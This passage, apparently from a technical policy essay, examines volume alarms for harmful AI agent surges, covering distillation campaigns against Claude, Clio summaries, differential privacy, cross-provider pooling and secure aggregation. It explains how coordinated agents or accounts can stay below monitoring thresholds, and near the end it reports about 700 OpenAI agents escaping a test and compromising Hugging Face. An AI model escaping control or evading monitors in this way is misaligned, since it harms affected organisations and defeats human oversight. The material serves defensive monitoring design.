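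If a company keeps its settings secret, outsiders can't judge the trigger. The company could set the limit so high that the trigger would never go off, or blame the trigger for a pause that managers ordered for other reasons. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the results of tests with simulated surges and the number of alarms, and to give an independent auditor the live settings. The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of each setting, a code that commits the company to the setting without revealing it. When the company retired and disclosed the setting, anyone could check that it had not changed the limit after an alarm. It would have to wait to disclose an old setting until that setting no longer gave away the new one.

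## Telling harmful surges apart without reading conversations

When a volume alarm goes off, the provider has to find out whether the extra traffic comes from customer demand, a software fault or something dangerous. Reading the conversations would often show which, but they may contain medical questions, company secrets and other people's personal details. The provider can learn a good deal from less intrusive data first.

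### Four levels of inspection

Totals are the least intrusive data. They show when traffic rose, by how much, and whether requests, tokens and tool calls rose together, but not who was responsible. Customers have little reason to object, because nobody can identify a single customer from a large total. Providers may object to publishing totals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that competitors could learn about a company's customers from its usage data.

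Metadata is information about a request other than its content, such as its time, account, size and network address. A provider can use it to distinguish a thousand long-standing customers who are each doing slightly more from a thousand accounts that someone opened yesterday with the same payment card. Metadata usually doesn't show what the model is doing for those accounts. It can also identify people, so users may object to its use even if nobody reads their messages. Anthropic has used metadata to trace accounts to individual researchers at a rival company, and the same technique would work on a journalist or a whistleblower.

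At the next level, an AI model reads many conversations and gives staff only a summary of the common themes. Staff might learn that thousands of accounts are asking for the same kind of code, without seeing any of the requests. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that some users may find this invasive. Some business customers have a stronger objection, because their contracts forbid the provider to store their data. Anthropic leaves out certain organisations with these "zero retention" agreements even when it summarises conversations for safety investigations. It presumably still counts their tokens to bill them, so a surge from them would appear in the totals and metadata but not in the summaries.

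Reading individual conversations gives reviewers the most detail, but people object to it more than to any other method. Reviewers may have to read distressing material, and customers' conversations often contain information about people who never agreed to share it. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an investigation in which the company found live passwords for a Russian government database. The IT worker who typed them in thought the model was Chinese, but the Chinese company had secretly passed the request to Claude.

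Patterns across accounts can reveal harm that someone reading one full conversation might miss. In another case from the same report, a group of dating apps used Claude to play invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

### Crowds and attacks on websites

Website operators have long had to distinguish sudden crowds of genuine visitors from attacks that flood or disable a site. *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) compares the two using server logs, which record each visitor's network address, the time and the page requested, so the method relies on metadata.

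One crowd made 9.2 million requests in 100 minutes to a site where viewers could play along with a television show. The other followed the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. The attacks were attempts to guess passwords and requests from computers infected with Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001.

Volume did not separate the two groups, since both crowds and attacks produced surges of varying length. Nor would a fast rise have been a safe sign of an attack. Traffic to the Chilean site climbed to half its eventual peak in about 40 seconds. Other features worked better:

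| Feature | Crowds | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that had visited the site before | 42.7% and 82.9% | 0 to 14.3% (Code Red) |
| Requests per visitor | Fell during the surge | Stayed steady, or came very fast from one address |
| Where visitors came from | Mostly large networks | Scattered across many networks (Code Red) |
| Pages requested | Many, with a few favourites | Usually one to three |

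Comparing networks depends on grouping visitors by network. In both kinds of event, few individual visitors had been to the site before, but a large internet provider's customers nearly always included someone who had. Infected computers were scattered across networks from which nobody had visited the site before.

The evidence for this difference is thin. Jung and colleagues could calculate the overlap for four Code Red logs, which contained between 28 and 192 attack requests each, far too few to overload a website. Their largest log had 35,657 attack requests but no ordinary visitors to compare them with. The crowd figures come from only two events. Wendell and Freedman later studied thousands of crowds on CoralCDN, a network that delivers pages for websites, in *Going Viral* (2011), and noted that earlier published evidence consisted of a few isolated examples.

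Some of these features carry over to AI agents better than others. An AI provider knows each account's history, which is more precise than a network address. A surge from newly opened accounts deserves suspicion, although the rush to Claude in March 2026 also brought in many new users. A surge from established accounts can still be harmful, because an agent may malfunction or a thief may use a customer's API key. Network addresses have also become less informative, since attackers can now send traffic through ordinary home connections.

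Requests per visitor probably wouldn't help much in telling harmful surges from harmless ones. People slow down or give up when a website is slow, whereas the infected computers kept a fixed pace. But an agent usually waits for the model's answer before taking its next step, so harmful and harmless agents would both slow down when the service did.

Sending the same prompt repeatedly is the nearest equivalent to requesting the same page repeatedly, but an insurer that processes 50,000 claims with one template does this too. Near-identical prompts from hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts are much harder to explain innocently.

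Mistakes also have different consequences. Jung and colleagues proposed their method for an overloaded site that already had to turn some visitors away. Its errors, which fell mostly on visitors from small networks, changed only which visitors were turned away. A mistaken automatic pause would cut off customers the service could have handled.

### The campaigns to copy Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed three campaigns in which the harmful traffic consisted largely of ordinary-looking requests. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation is standard, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using it on Claude, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

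The three companies made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of them, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. They wanted examples of Claude writing code, using tools and reasoning through problems. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

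They bought access from resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Several kinds of metadata helped expose the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, had identical usage patterns and sent requests at coordinated times, as if a program were dividing the work among them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to link, but request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic linked another campaign to MiniMax through metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their services.

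Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many genuine customers would also have tried the new model, so the switch is useful evidence only because Anthropic could already see that the accounts were acting together.

The content of the prompts also mattered. One typical prompt, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, was unremarkable on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic did not say in its announcement which signal first drew attention to each campaign, so the case doesn't prove that metadata alone would have been enough.

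Monitoring total traffic would almost certainly have missed the campaigns. If each of the 16 million exchanges used 10,000 tokens, together they used 160 billion, which a service handling 32 billion tokens a minute would process in five minutes. Spread over an assumed 30 days, the exchanges would have made up about 0.01 percent of that service's traffic. The average account made about 670 exchanges in total, so a limit on each account could easily have missed the campaigns too.

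Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's September 2026 report attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At 10,000 tokens each, that peak is still only 0.07 percent of the traffic on the same service. Anthropic's first public count, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, was 28.8 million exchanges from April 22 to June 5. Either the campaign grew quickly after that or the first count missed much of it.

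Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. This would get past most content checks because the requests were genuine. It would also get past volume limits because the almost 300,000 requests, sent over ten days, were spread across 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. At that pace, only the links between the accounts could reveal such a campaign.

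Anthropic now looks for metadata that connects accounts to resale networks and tries to identify the organisation behind them before acting, because banning accounts one at a time had achieved little. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic has time to investigate because copying a model takes weeks. In a fast emergency, a provider would need the same signals within minutes. It could check some of them that quickly, such as account age and shared payment cards, but not a rival's product plans.

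The company has also made the copying less rewarding. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut harvested data by 90 to 99 percent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. They work even on accounts Anthropic has not identified, which is a considerable advantage over any alarm.

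### Machine-made summaries

Metadata might show that 5,000 accounts belong together without showing what they are doing. Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, can help identify the activity. One model briefly describes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes any summary that contains private information. Analysts see the groups and can sort them by features such as size or growth.

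To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. It reconstructed the broad categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a provider could afford to compare large samples from before and during a surge.

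Anthropic has already used Clio to find coordinated misuse. In one case, Clio grouped many conversations from different accounts, all requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model that could operate a computer, when it did not yet know what kinds of misuse to expect.

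For safety work, however, Anthropic switches off some of the privacy protections. It keeps small groups, skips the final check and can trace results back to accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells customers that Clio shows employees only broad patterns and never analyses a specific customer's behaviour. That assurance can only apply to general research on usage. A provider investigating a surge would need the more intrusive version to know which accounts to restrict.

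Clio is also poor at finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse, and it cannot prove that a pattern is absent. The 94 percent figure is for broad topics in artificial data. The corresponding 6 percent error rate is hundreds of times the share of traffic that the February campaigns might have produced, so a good score on that test is little evidence that Clio can find a small dangerous group. Anthropic did not take automatic action on Clio's results alone when it published the paper, and a designer should be equally wary of letting summaries trigger a pause directly.

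Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot with teams at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing the originals. The sample left out API customers and business plans, so it missed much of the traffic a volume trigger would monitor.

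In the pilot, researchers wrote questions that Claude answered for every conversation. A badly worded question produces misleading categories, and the errors are hard to catch because nobody can check the categories against the conversations. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside teams practised on a public collection of chats instead, and some questions that had worked there failed on real Claude traffic. A provider that wants to use summaries in an emergency should therefore write and test its questions well in advance.

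How private the summaries are is also disputed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. An attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew a target's age, gender and one symptom recovered the person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. The attacker's answers were almost always right, but the attack worked less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

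Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how practical the attack was, and described protections it was exploring. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the 2026 pilot and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who both planted conversations and saw the published results. The two findings are compatible because the audit covered only the attacks it tested.

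The danger is smaller if the summaries never leave the company. But the experiment also showed that a determined user can influence Clio's summaries, because they depend on text that users write. Request counts are much harder to falsify this way, so a provider should check a reassuring summary against the metadata before dismissing an alarm.

### Publishing counts without exposing customers

Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to Clio because it produces detailed text. Such guarantees are much easier to apply to counts. A provider's internal alarm can use exact traffic counts. But if the provider publishes those counts so that outsiders can judge the alarm, or shares them with other companies, a change in them could reveal what a large customer is doing.

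Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, give the standard definition. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of data that differ only in one individual's contribution, and let *M* be the method that produces the published figure. For every set *S* of possible results, the method must satisfy:

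Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits how much one individual can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. δ allows small exceptions to this limit and is zero in the strictest version. If an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain customer was active, seeing the published figure could raise that estimate to at most 73 percent when ε is 1 and δ is zero.

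In an illustrative case, a service handles 32 billion tokens a minute and wants to hide any customer who uses up to 1.9 million a minute, or about a trillion a year. For a single published total, the usual method adds noise with an average size equal to the customer's maximum contribution divided by ε:

1.9 million ÷ 1 = 1.9 million tokens

That is about 0.006 percent of the total, which is trivial.

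Publishing a figure every minute is much harder, because an outsider can combine the 1,440 figures from one day. Under simple composition, the privacy losses add up. To keep the whole day within a budget of 1, the provider can spend only 1/1,440 on each figure:

1.9 million × 1,440 ≈ 2.74 billion tokens

The noise now averages about 8.6 percent of the total. In roughly one minute in six, it would raise the published figure by 10 percent or more. To keep false alarms from noise to one in 10 million minutes, an alarm based on these figures would need a limit of about 2.3 times normal traffic.

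Continual-counting methods reduce the noise in a running total. If a customer is active for only one minute early in the day, those tokens count towards every later running total, so adding fresh noise to each total would again require noise averaging up to 2.74 billion tokens. The binary tree method instead adds noise to the sums of blocks of time. Over eight minutes, the blocks are the single minutes, the consecutive pairs, the two halves and the whole period. To publish the total after seven minutes, the provider adds the noisy sums for minutes 1 to 4, minutes 5 and 6, and minute 7.

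Each minute belongs to only four of these blocks. In a full day it belongs to at most 11, because the blocks double in length from one minute to 1,024. The budget is therefore split 11 ways rather than 1,440. A running total combines at most ten noisy sums, and their errors partly cancel, so the typical error is under 100 million tokens. Bairaktari and colleagues proved that no strictly private method can make the worst error grow more slowly with the number of readings than this one does. Better designs can still reduce the noise by a constant factor, and *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) describes one.

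These methods assume that each individual contributes only once. A business whose agents run all day contributes to every block, and the tree would make its minute-by-minute figures noisier than simple composition does. For such a customer, the provider could publish hourly totals, which would reduce the average noise from 8.6 percent to about 0.14 percent but delay any warning. It could also accept a δ of one in a million and use noise that follows a bell curve. By a standard formula, this would cut the noise's standard deviation from about 12 percent of each minute's total to about 1.2 percent.

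Counts of narrow slices of traffic are the most likely to reveal a small group of hackers, but the noise also distorts them most, because it depends on the largest customer the provider wants to hide and not on the size of the slice. If one tool accounts for 1 percent of traffic, or 320 million tokens a minute, noise averaging 2.74 billion is more than eight times the real figure.

Differential privacy also hides attackers as thoroughly as it hides other users. If an attack comes from one account that stays within the limit of 1.9 million tokens a minute, the published figures are designed not to reveal it. A provider would do better to keep exact counts by account and tool for its own alarms, strictly limit who can see them, and publish only broad totals with noise added.

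## Adding up activity across providers

A group of agents can spread its work across several providers so that no single company notices a surge. At a service handling 32 billion tokens a minute, 64,000 agents would add 10 percent to traffic. Spread evenly across five such services, they would add only 2 percent to each. Providers might detect the agents sooner if they combined their counts. A combined count would also help explain some surges, because customers who switch providers raise traffic at the new provider without raising the total.

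### What each company can count

Several companies may handle the same piece of work. For example, a shopping agent might send its requests to Claude through a routing service. Claude might run in a data centre that Anthropic rents, while a network company carries the traffic and the agent pays for an order through a bank's website.

| Company | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Requests, tokens and accounts for its own models | The same customer's use of other companies' models |
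| Cloud host | Computing power, electricity and data used by each tenant | Usually the individual requests |
| Routing service | Its customers' requests to many companies' models | Customers who go directly to a provider |
| Network company | Connections, addresses and amounts of data | Usually tokens, and anything that takes another route |
| Tool operator, such as the bank | Visits, logins and payments on its own service | Which model was involved, and often whether an agent was |

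Anthropic might see this agent's requests only as part of the routing service's account, mixed with those of many other customers. The host would know even less about them. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for one data centre. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, the maker of the rival model Grok, could presumably measure how much electricity Anthropic's machines use, but could not see what Claude is doing or for whom.

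Companies that carry traffic already act automatically on this kind of partial information, sometimes with bad results. OpenAI (2026) describes an outage on July 23 that began when a maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic to and from one region. Services first recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but the provider's automatic defences against flooding attacks then disrupted the network again, and full recovery took another three hours. The surge of returning traffic may have looked like an attack to a company that could see only connections and data.

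### OpenRouter's share

Routing services see the most of how customers divide their work among models. The best known is OpenRouter, which gives developers one API for many companies' models. It can also automatically switch a customer's requests to another provider when the first is slow, expensive or down (Marks, 2026).

OpenRouter handled 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). That is about 17.7 billion a minute, up 37 percent from September and nearly 25 times the January level. API keys that OpenRouter labels as agentic produced 76 percent of the tokens, compared with 8 percent a year earlier. OpenRouter assigns those labels monthly, so they would be of little use to an alarm that must react within minutes.

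Nobody publishes a total for the whole industry, so OpenRouter's exact share is unknown, but public figures allow a rough upper limit. Google's latest API figure and OpenAI's figure from March add up to about 47 billion tokens a minute. That sum already includes the OpenRouter traffic that goes to those two companies. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, found that Chinese open-source models had come to make up more than half of OpenRouter's usage. If that still holds, at least 9 billion of OpenRouter's 17.7 billion tokens a minute go to other providers, which brings the known traffic to about 56 billion. OpenRouter handles a little under a third of that. Its real share must be considerably smaller, because the total leaves out Anthropic, most Chinese traffic and OpenAI's growth since March.

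The share has certainly risen. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) put OpenRouter at just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025, when OpenAI's API had recently averaged 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter now averages about 25 trillion. Some of this growth may be existing work moved to OpenRouter by customers who used to buy directly from a model company.

*OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a growing number of routing firms that compete with OpenRouter, and large companies can run their own routing software behind a firewall. A customer who switched between these services would seem to vanish from one and appear as new business at another.

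### The outages of September 3, 2026

On the morning of Thursday, September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were failing at the same time. The times below are Pacific and come from company statements and status pages, as reported by WIRED and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:37–5:56 | One model, Claude Sonnet 5, has a short outage |
| 6:23 | Anthropic reports errors in several Claude models |
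| 6:30 | xAI reports that Grok is failing on all its platforms |
| 7:43 | A routing error makes ChatGPT and Codex unavailable to some users |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 9:16 | Anthropic's outage ends |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:05 | xAI marks its outage as resolved |

Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that the three services were affected simultaneously for 93 minutes. That matches the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Claude's recovery, but only 34 of those minutes came before OpenAI's fix, and about an hour came after it. The longer figure is defensible because OpenAI's status page recorded another period of errors later, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

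Each company gave its own explanation. OpenAI blamed the routing error. Anthropic told Gizmodo that it had experienced "an infrastructure issue" and did not name an outside supplier. SpaceX said its Memphis computing centre had suffered an outage, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Users also complained about Gemini, but Google recorded no incident.

Before most of these explanations appeared, 9to5Google suggested that the trouble might involve Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that all three companies use, because reports of Azure faults were rising too. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, cited that article but went further, writing that a suspected Azure problem appeared to be "at the heart" of the outages. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also mentions the theory, describing the link as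 possible but unconfirmed. It dates the event to June 3, 2024.

Azure is very unlikely to explain all three outages, since OpenAI and SpaceX each named a fault of their own. Notebookcheck also found no entry for that day in Azure's public history for the suspected region. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare said it was operating normally. The Azure theory did have some basis, because Microsoft's email services were failing at around the same time, according to The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages* (2026).

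A link between Claude and Grok is more plausible. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, and the two companies reported trouble seven minutes apart, though neither confirmed a connection. But Anthropic had rented all of the Colossus 1 data centre, so Grok was presumably running on other machines, and a single fault would have had to affect both sets of machines. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a shared dependency that public status pages don't show.

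Over 90 days, ChatGPT was down for about 467 minutes and Claude's website for about 778, according to Notebookcheck. If the failures were independent, both would be down at the same time for about 11 minutes a year, so a 34-minute overlap would happen by chance roughly once in three years. Outages probably cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are changing software, which would make chance overlaps more common than this rough estimate.

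ITPro also reports that users on X suggested people who found Claude and Grok down had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, because ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports that rivals became busier during another ChatGPT outage, so users do seem to switch services during outages. But OpenAI blamed the ChatGPT outage that followed Claude's on a routing error, which can overload machines without any new users. In a separate incident, OpenAI accidentally sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity, which disrupted the site for about 40 minutes. Counts of ChatGPT's traffic between 6:23 and 7:43 would be the best evidence on whether users moved, but none of the press reports includes them.

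### Movement between providers

A pooled count could help a company tell whether a surge comes from new activity or from customers switching from a rival. In a hypothetical example, three providers each handle 10 billion tokens a minute.

| Provider | Before | Some customers leave A for C | A fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 7 billion | 0 |
| B | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
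| C | 10 billion | 13 billion | 13 billion |
| Total | 30 billion | 30 billion | 23 billion |

Provider C has a 30 percent surge in both cases. An alarm set at 20 percent would pause its service just as customers were relying on it as a backup. The total stays flat in the first case and falls in the second, so an alarm on the total would not go off.

The providers would need to pool completed requests rather than attempts. If a program tried provider A four times before switching to C, pooling attempts would count one piece of work five times. OpenAI describes an outage in which successful ChatGPT conversation requests fell by about 35 percent at the worst point while retries temporarily increased traffic.

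A flat total also provides only limited reassurance. If A banned a group of harmful agents and they resumed work at C, the figures would match the middle column.

### How much pooling helps

Pooling works by averaging out ordinary variation. Suppose five equal providers each see a 2 percent rise, as they would with the 64,000 agents. If each provider's traffic normally varies by 2 percent around its baseline, the rise is one standard deviation, which is unremarkable.

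When the five providers add their counts together, the total also rises by 2 percent. If their ordinary ups and downs are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only 2 ÷ √5, or about 0.9 percent. The rise is then 2.2 standard deviations. If the ups and downs have a correlation of 0.5, they cancel much less, so the total has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent and the rise is only 1.3 standard deviations.

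For *n* equal providers whose variations all have correlation ρ with one another, the general formula is:

pooled rise = single-provider rise × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Both rises are in standard deviations. The table applies the formula to a rise of one standard deviation at each provider.

| Providers | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
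| 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the pooled rise cannot exceed 1.41 standard deviations, so adding providers beyond the first few barely increases it. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of a large pool.

Pooling the providers' counts speeds up detection, but less so if their traffic is correlated. A cumulative sum set to give one false alarm in about 19 years takes 29 minutes on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation in one provider's count. Detecting the same rise across all five providers in the pooled count would take about 9 minutes if they were independent and about 19 if their correlation were 0.5. All three times would be longer on real traffic, which comes in bursts.

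Some correlation between providers' traffic is almost unavoidable. A baseline can account for regular differences between working hours, evenings and weekends, but not for a news story that sends people to every chatbot at once. When one company launches a model, developers may run the same tests on its rivals. An update to a popular coding tool that works with several companies' models could raise traffic at all of them within the hour. By contrast, when customers switch providers, one company's traffic falls as another's rises, which makes the total steadier.

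Engineers can remove some shared variation by comparing providers. If activity is up 3 percent at four providers and 10 percent at the fifth, news that affected all five doesn't explain the fifth's extra rise. But this comparison would also hide a harmful rise that affected all five equally, and the main reason for pooling is to find that kind of rise.

Pooling makes a surge at a single company harder to detect. A 10 percent rise at one of the five providers is five standard deviations in that provider's own count, but it raises the total by only 2 percent, which is at most 2.2 standard deviations. Each provider would therefore need to keep its own alarm.

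### Obstacles to a single total

Double counting is the most basic problem. A request that goes through OpenRouter to a Google model appears in both companies' records. If a customer using 1 billion tokens a minute switched from buying directly from Google to buying the same service through OpenRouter, Google's count would stay the same, but OpenRouter's count and the combined total would each rise by 1 billion tokens a minute. Resellers that hide the source of their requests make the overlap harder to remove. The cleanest rule is to count each request only where the model runs and use routing services' figures as a check.

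Companies also measure activity differently. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, so the same text may be 1,000 tokens at one company and 1,300 at another. If the customers who moved from A to C in the earlier example took the same work with them, their 3 billion tokens would become 3.9 billion. The total would rise by 3 percent, more than the 2 percent rise the pool is meant to detect. Differences in how companies count cached text, reasoning tokens and sessions cause similar errors. Each company could instead submit its percentage change from its own baseline, weighted by its usual size. That would remove most fixed differences between companies, but not the false rise when customers move.

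Commercial secrecy is a strong reason for companies not to take part, since rivals could use minute-by-minute figures to judge whether a product launch succeeded or a big customer left. Companies are guarded even about their failures. BTW Media points out that OpenAI listed 18 affected components in one incident but did not publish the error rate. OpenRouter is more open. Its *LLM Rankings* orders models by the tokens OpenRouter processes, and anyone may reuse the data. But OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models, so it presumably has less to lose from showing which are popular.

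Competition law could stop even willing companies from sharing their activity figures. Rivals who know one another's current sales can more easily coordinate prices or divide up customers. Authorities tend to worry less about old figures that an independent body has combined, but an alarm needs figures from the last few minutes. The companies would probably want legal clearance first, and a system that hides each member's count from the others would help their case.

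Foreign providers may refuse to join, or their governments may forbid it. A pool of American companies would then miss their traffic, but the popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter doesn't show how much. Any company with suitable machines can host an open-source model, so some requests to Chinese models may never leave the United States.

EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) covers a group of small providers that together handled about 157 million tokens a minute. Leaving them out would hardly change an industry total. But if 64,000 agents moved there, they would need about 20 times the group's usual traffic. The companies would notice the surge or run out of capacity, but a total that excluded them would miss it. No provider's count would include models running on private machines.

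### Adding the counts in secret

Secure aggregation lets companies calculate a total without revealing their own figures to one another or to whoever adds them up. Suppose companies A, B and C are handling 30, 20 and 10 billion tokens a minute. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, which one company adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 47, A and C choose 81, and B and C choose 12.

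| Company | True figure | Calculation | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 + 47 + 81 | 158 |
| B | 20 | 20 − 47 + 12 | −15 |
| C | 10 | 10 − 81 − 12 | −83 |
| Total | 60 | | 60 |

Each random number appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel in the sum. Real systems use very large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a masked figure on its own reveals nothing about a company's traffic. The companies also need new random numbers every minute, because if A used the same ones twice, the difference between its two messages would equal the change in its traffic.

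The total still reveals some information. Company A can subtract its own 30 and learn that B and C have 30 between them. If A and B share their figures, they can work out C's. Including more companies makes this harder. Differential privacy can hide more by adding noise to the total, but the noise makes the alarm somewhat less reliable.

The basic method also fails if a company drops out halfway. Without C's message, the other two messages add up to 143 instead of 50, because the random numbers those companies share with C no longer cancel. Three large providers had trouble at once on September 3, so a pool would have to expect missing messages at the worst moments. More complex versions let the remaining companies reconstruct the missing random numbers and recover the sum of their own counts. They would then have to compare that sum with a baseline that also excluded C, or the missing traffic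 would look like a fall in activity.

False figures are harder to deal with. If C reported 40 instead of 10, through a software fault or to force a pause on its rivals, the total would be 90 and nobody could see which company was responsible. Cryptographic checks can confirm that a hidden figure lies within an agreed range, but not that it is true.

Even an honest total doesn't show where a rise began. Suppose it goes from 60 to 66 billion in the next minute. Very different events could produce that figure:

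| What happened | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every company grew by 10 percent | 33 | 22 | 11 | 66 |
| C grew by 60 percent | 30 | 20 | 16 | 66 |
| A lost customers to C, which also gained new activity | 20 | 20 | 26 | 66 |

In the first case, the companies might look for a shared cause, such as a news event or a malicious instruction spreading among their customers. In the second, only C has anything to investigate. To find out which case applies, each company could compare its own count with its baseline and report whether it was unusual, which reveals much less than the count itself. They could also run secure sums for individual tools or types of customer. But each extra sum reveals a little more, and if only one member of the pool offers a certain tool, the total for that tool is that company's figure.

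## What the alarm should do

A volume alarm could first page the engineer on duty without stopping anything, and leave harsher measures until the evidence is stronger. The table lists five responses in order of force. The speeds are assumptions for a provider that has already built and tested each response.

| Response | Speed | Harm it could prevent | Harm if the alarm is false | How to reverse it |
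|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a duty officer | Seconds to send, 5 to 30 minutes for a decision | Harm that grows slowly | A wasted hour and less trust in the next alert | Close the alert |
| Slow the fastest-growing accounts | Under a minute | Runaway agents on a few accounts | Delays for customers whose business is growing | Restore the old rate limits |
| Refuse new agent sessions | Under a minute, but running agents continue | Agents launching more agents | New work has to wait | Admit new sessions gradually |
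| Suspend tools with outside effects | Seconds for tools the provider runs, longer for customers' own | Payments, messages and attacks on other systems | Tasks stop halfway | Check interrupted actions, then restore one type of tool at a time |
| Stop the whole service | Minutes | Anything that needs the provider's models | Every customer loses the service | Restart in stages, possibly over hours |

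Slowing accounts helps mainly by giving the provider more time to respond. Suppose agents double every five minutes and need the model's help to launch each copy. Halving their request rate would stretch the doubling time to about ten minutes, so in half an hour they would grow 8-fold instead of 64-fold. Slowing accounts fails if the agents spread across thousands of accounts that each grow only a little. Refusing new sessions would still work, though a provider that cannot identify sessions would have to cap simultaneous requests instead.

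The organisation under attack can sometimes act more narrowly than the AI provider. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

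### When acting is worth the cost

A provider should act on an alarm when the loss it can expect to prevent exceeds the cost it can expect to cause by mistake:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is real, L is the loss the response would prevent in a real emergency, and C is the cost of the response in a false alarm. Rearranging gives the lowest probability that justifies acting:

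p > C ÷ (L + C)

The figures below are invented.

| Response | Loss prevented (L) | Cost if false (C) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a duty officer | $20 million | $1,000 | 0.005% |
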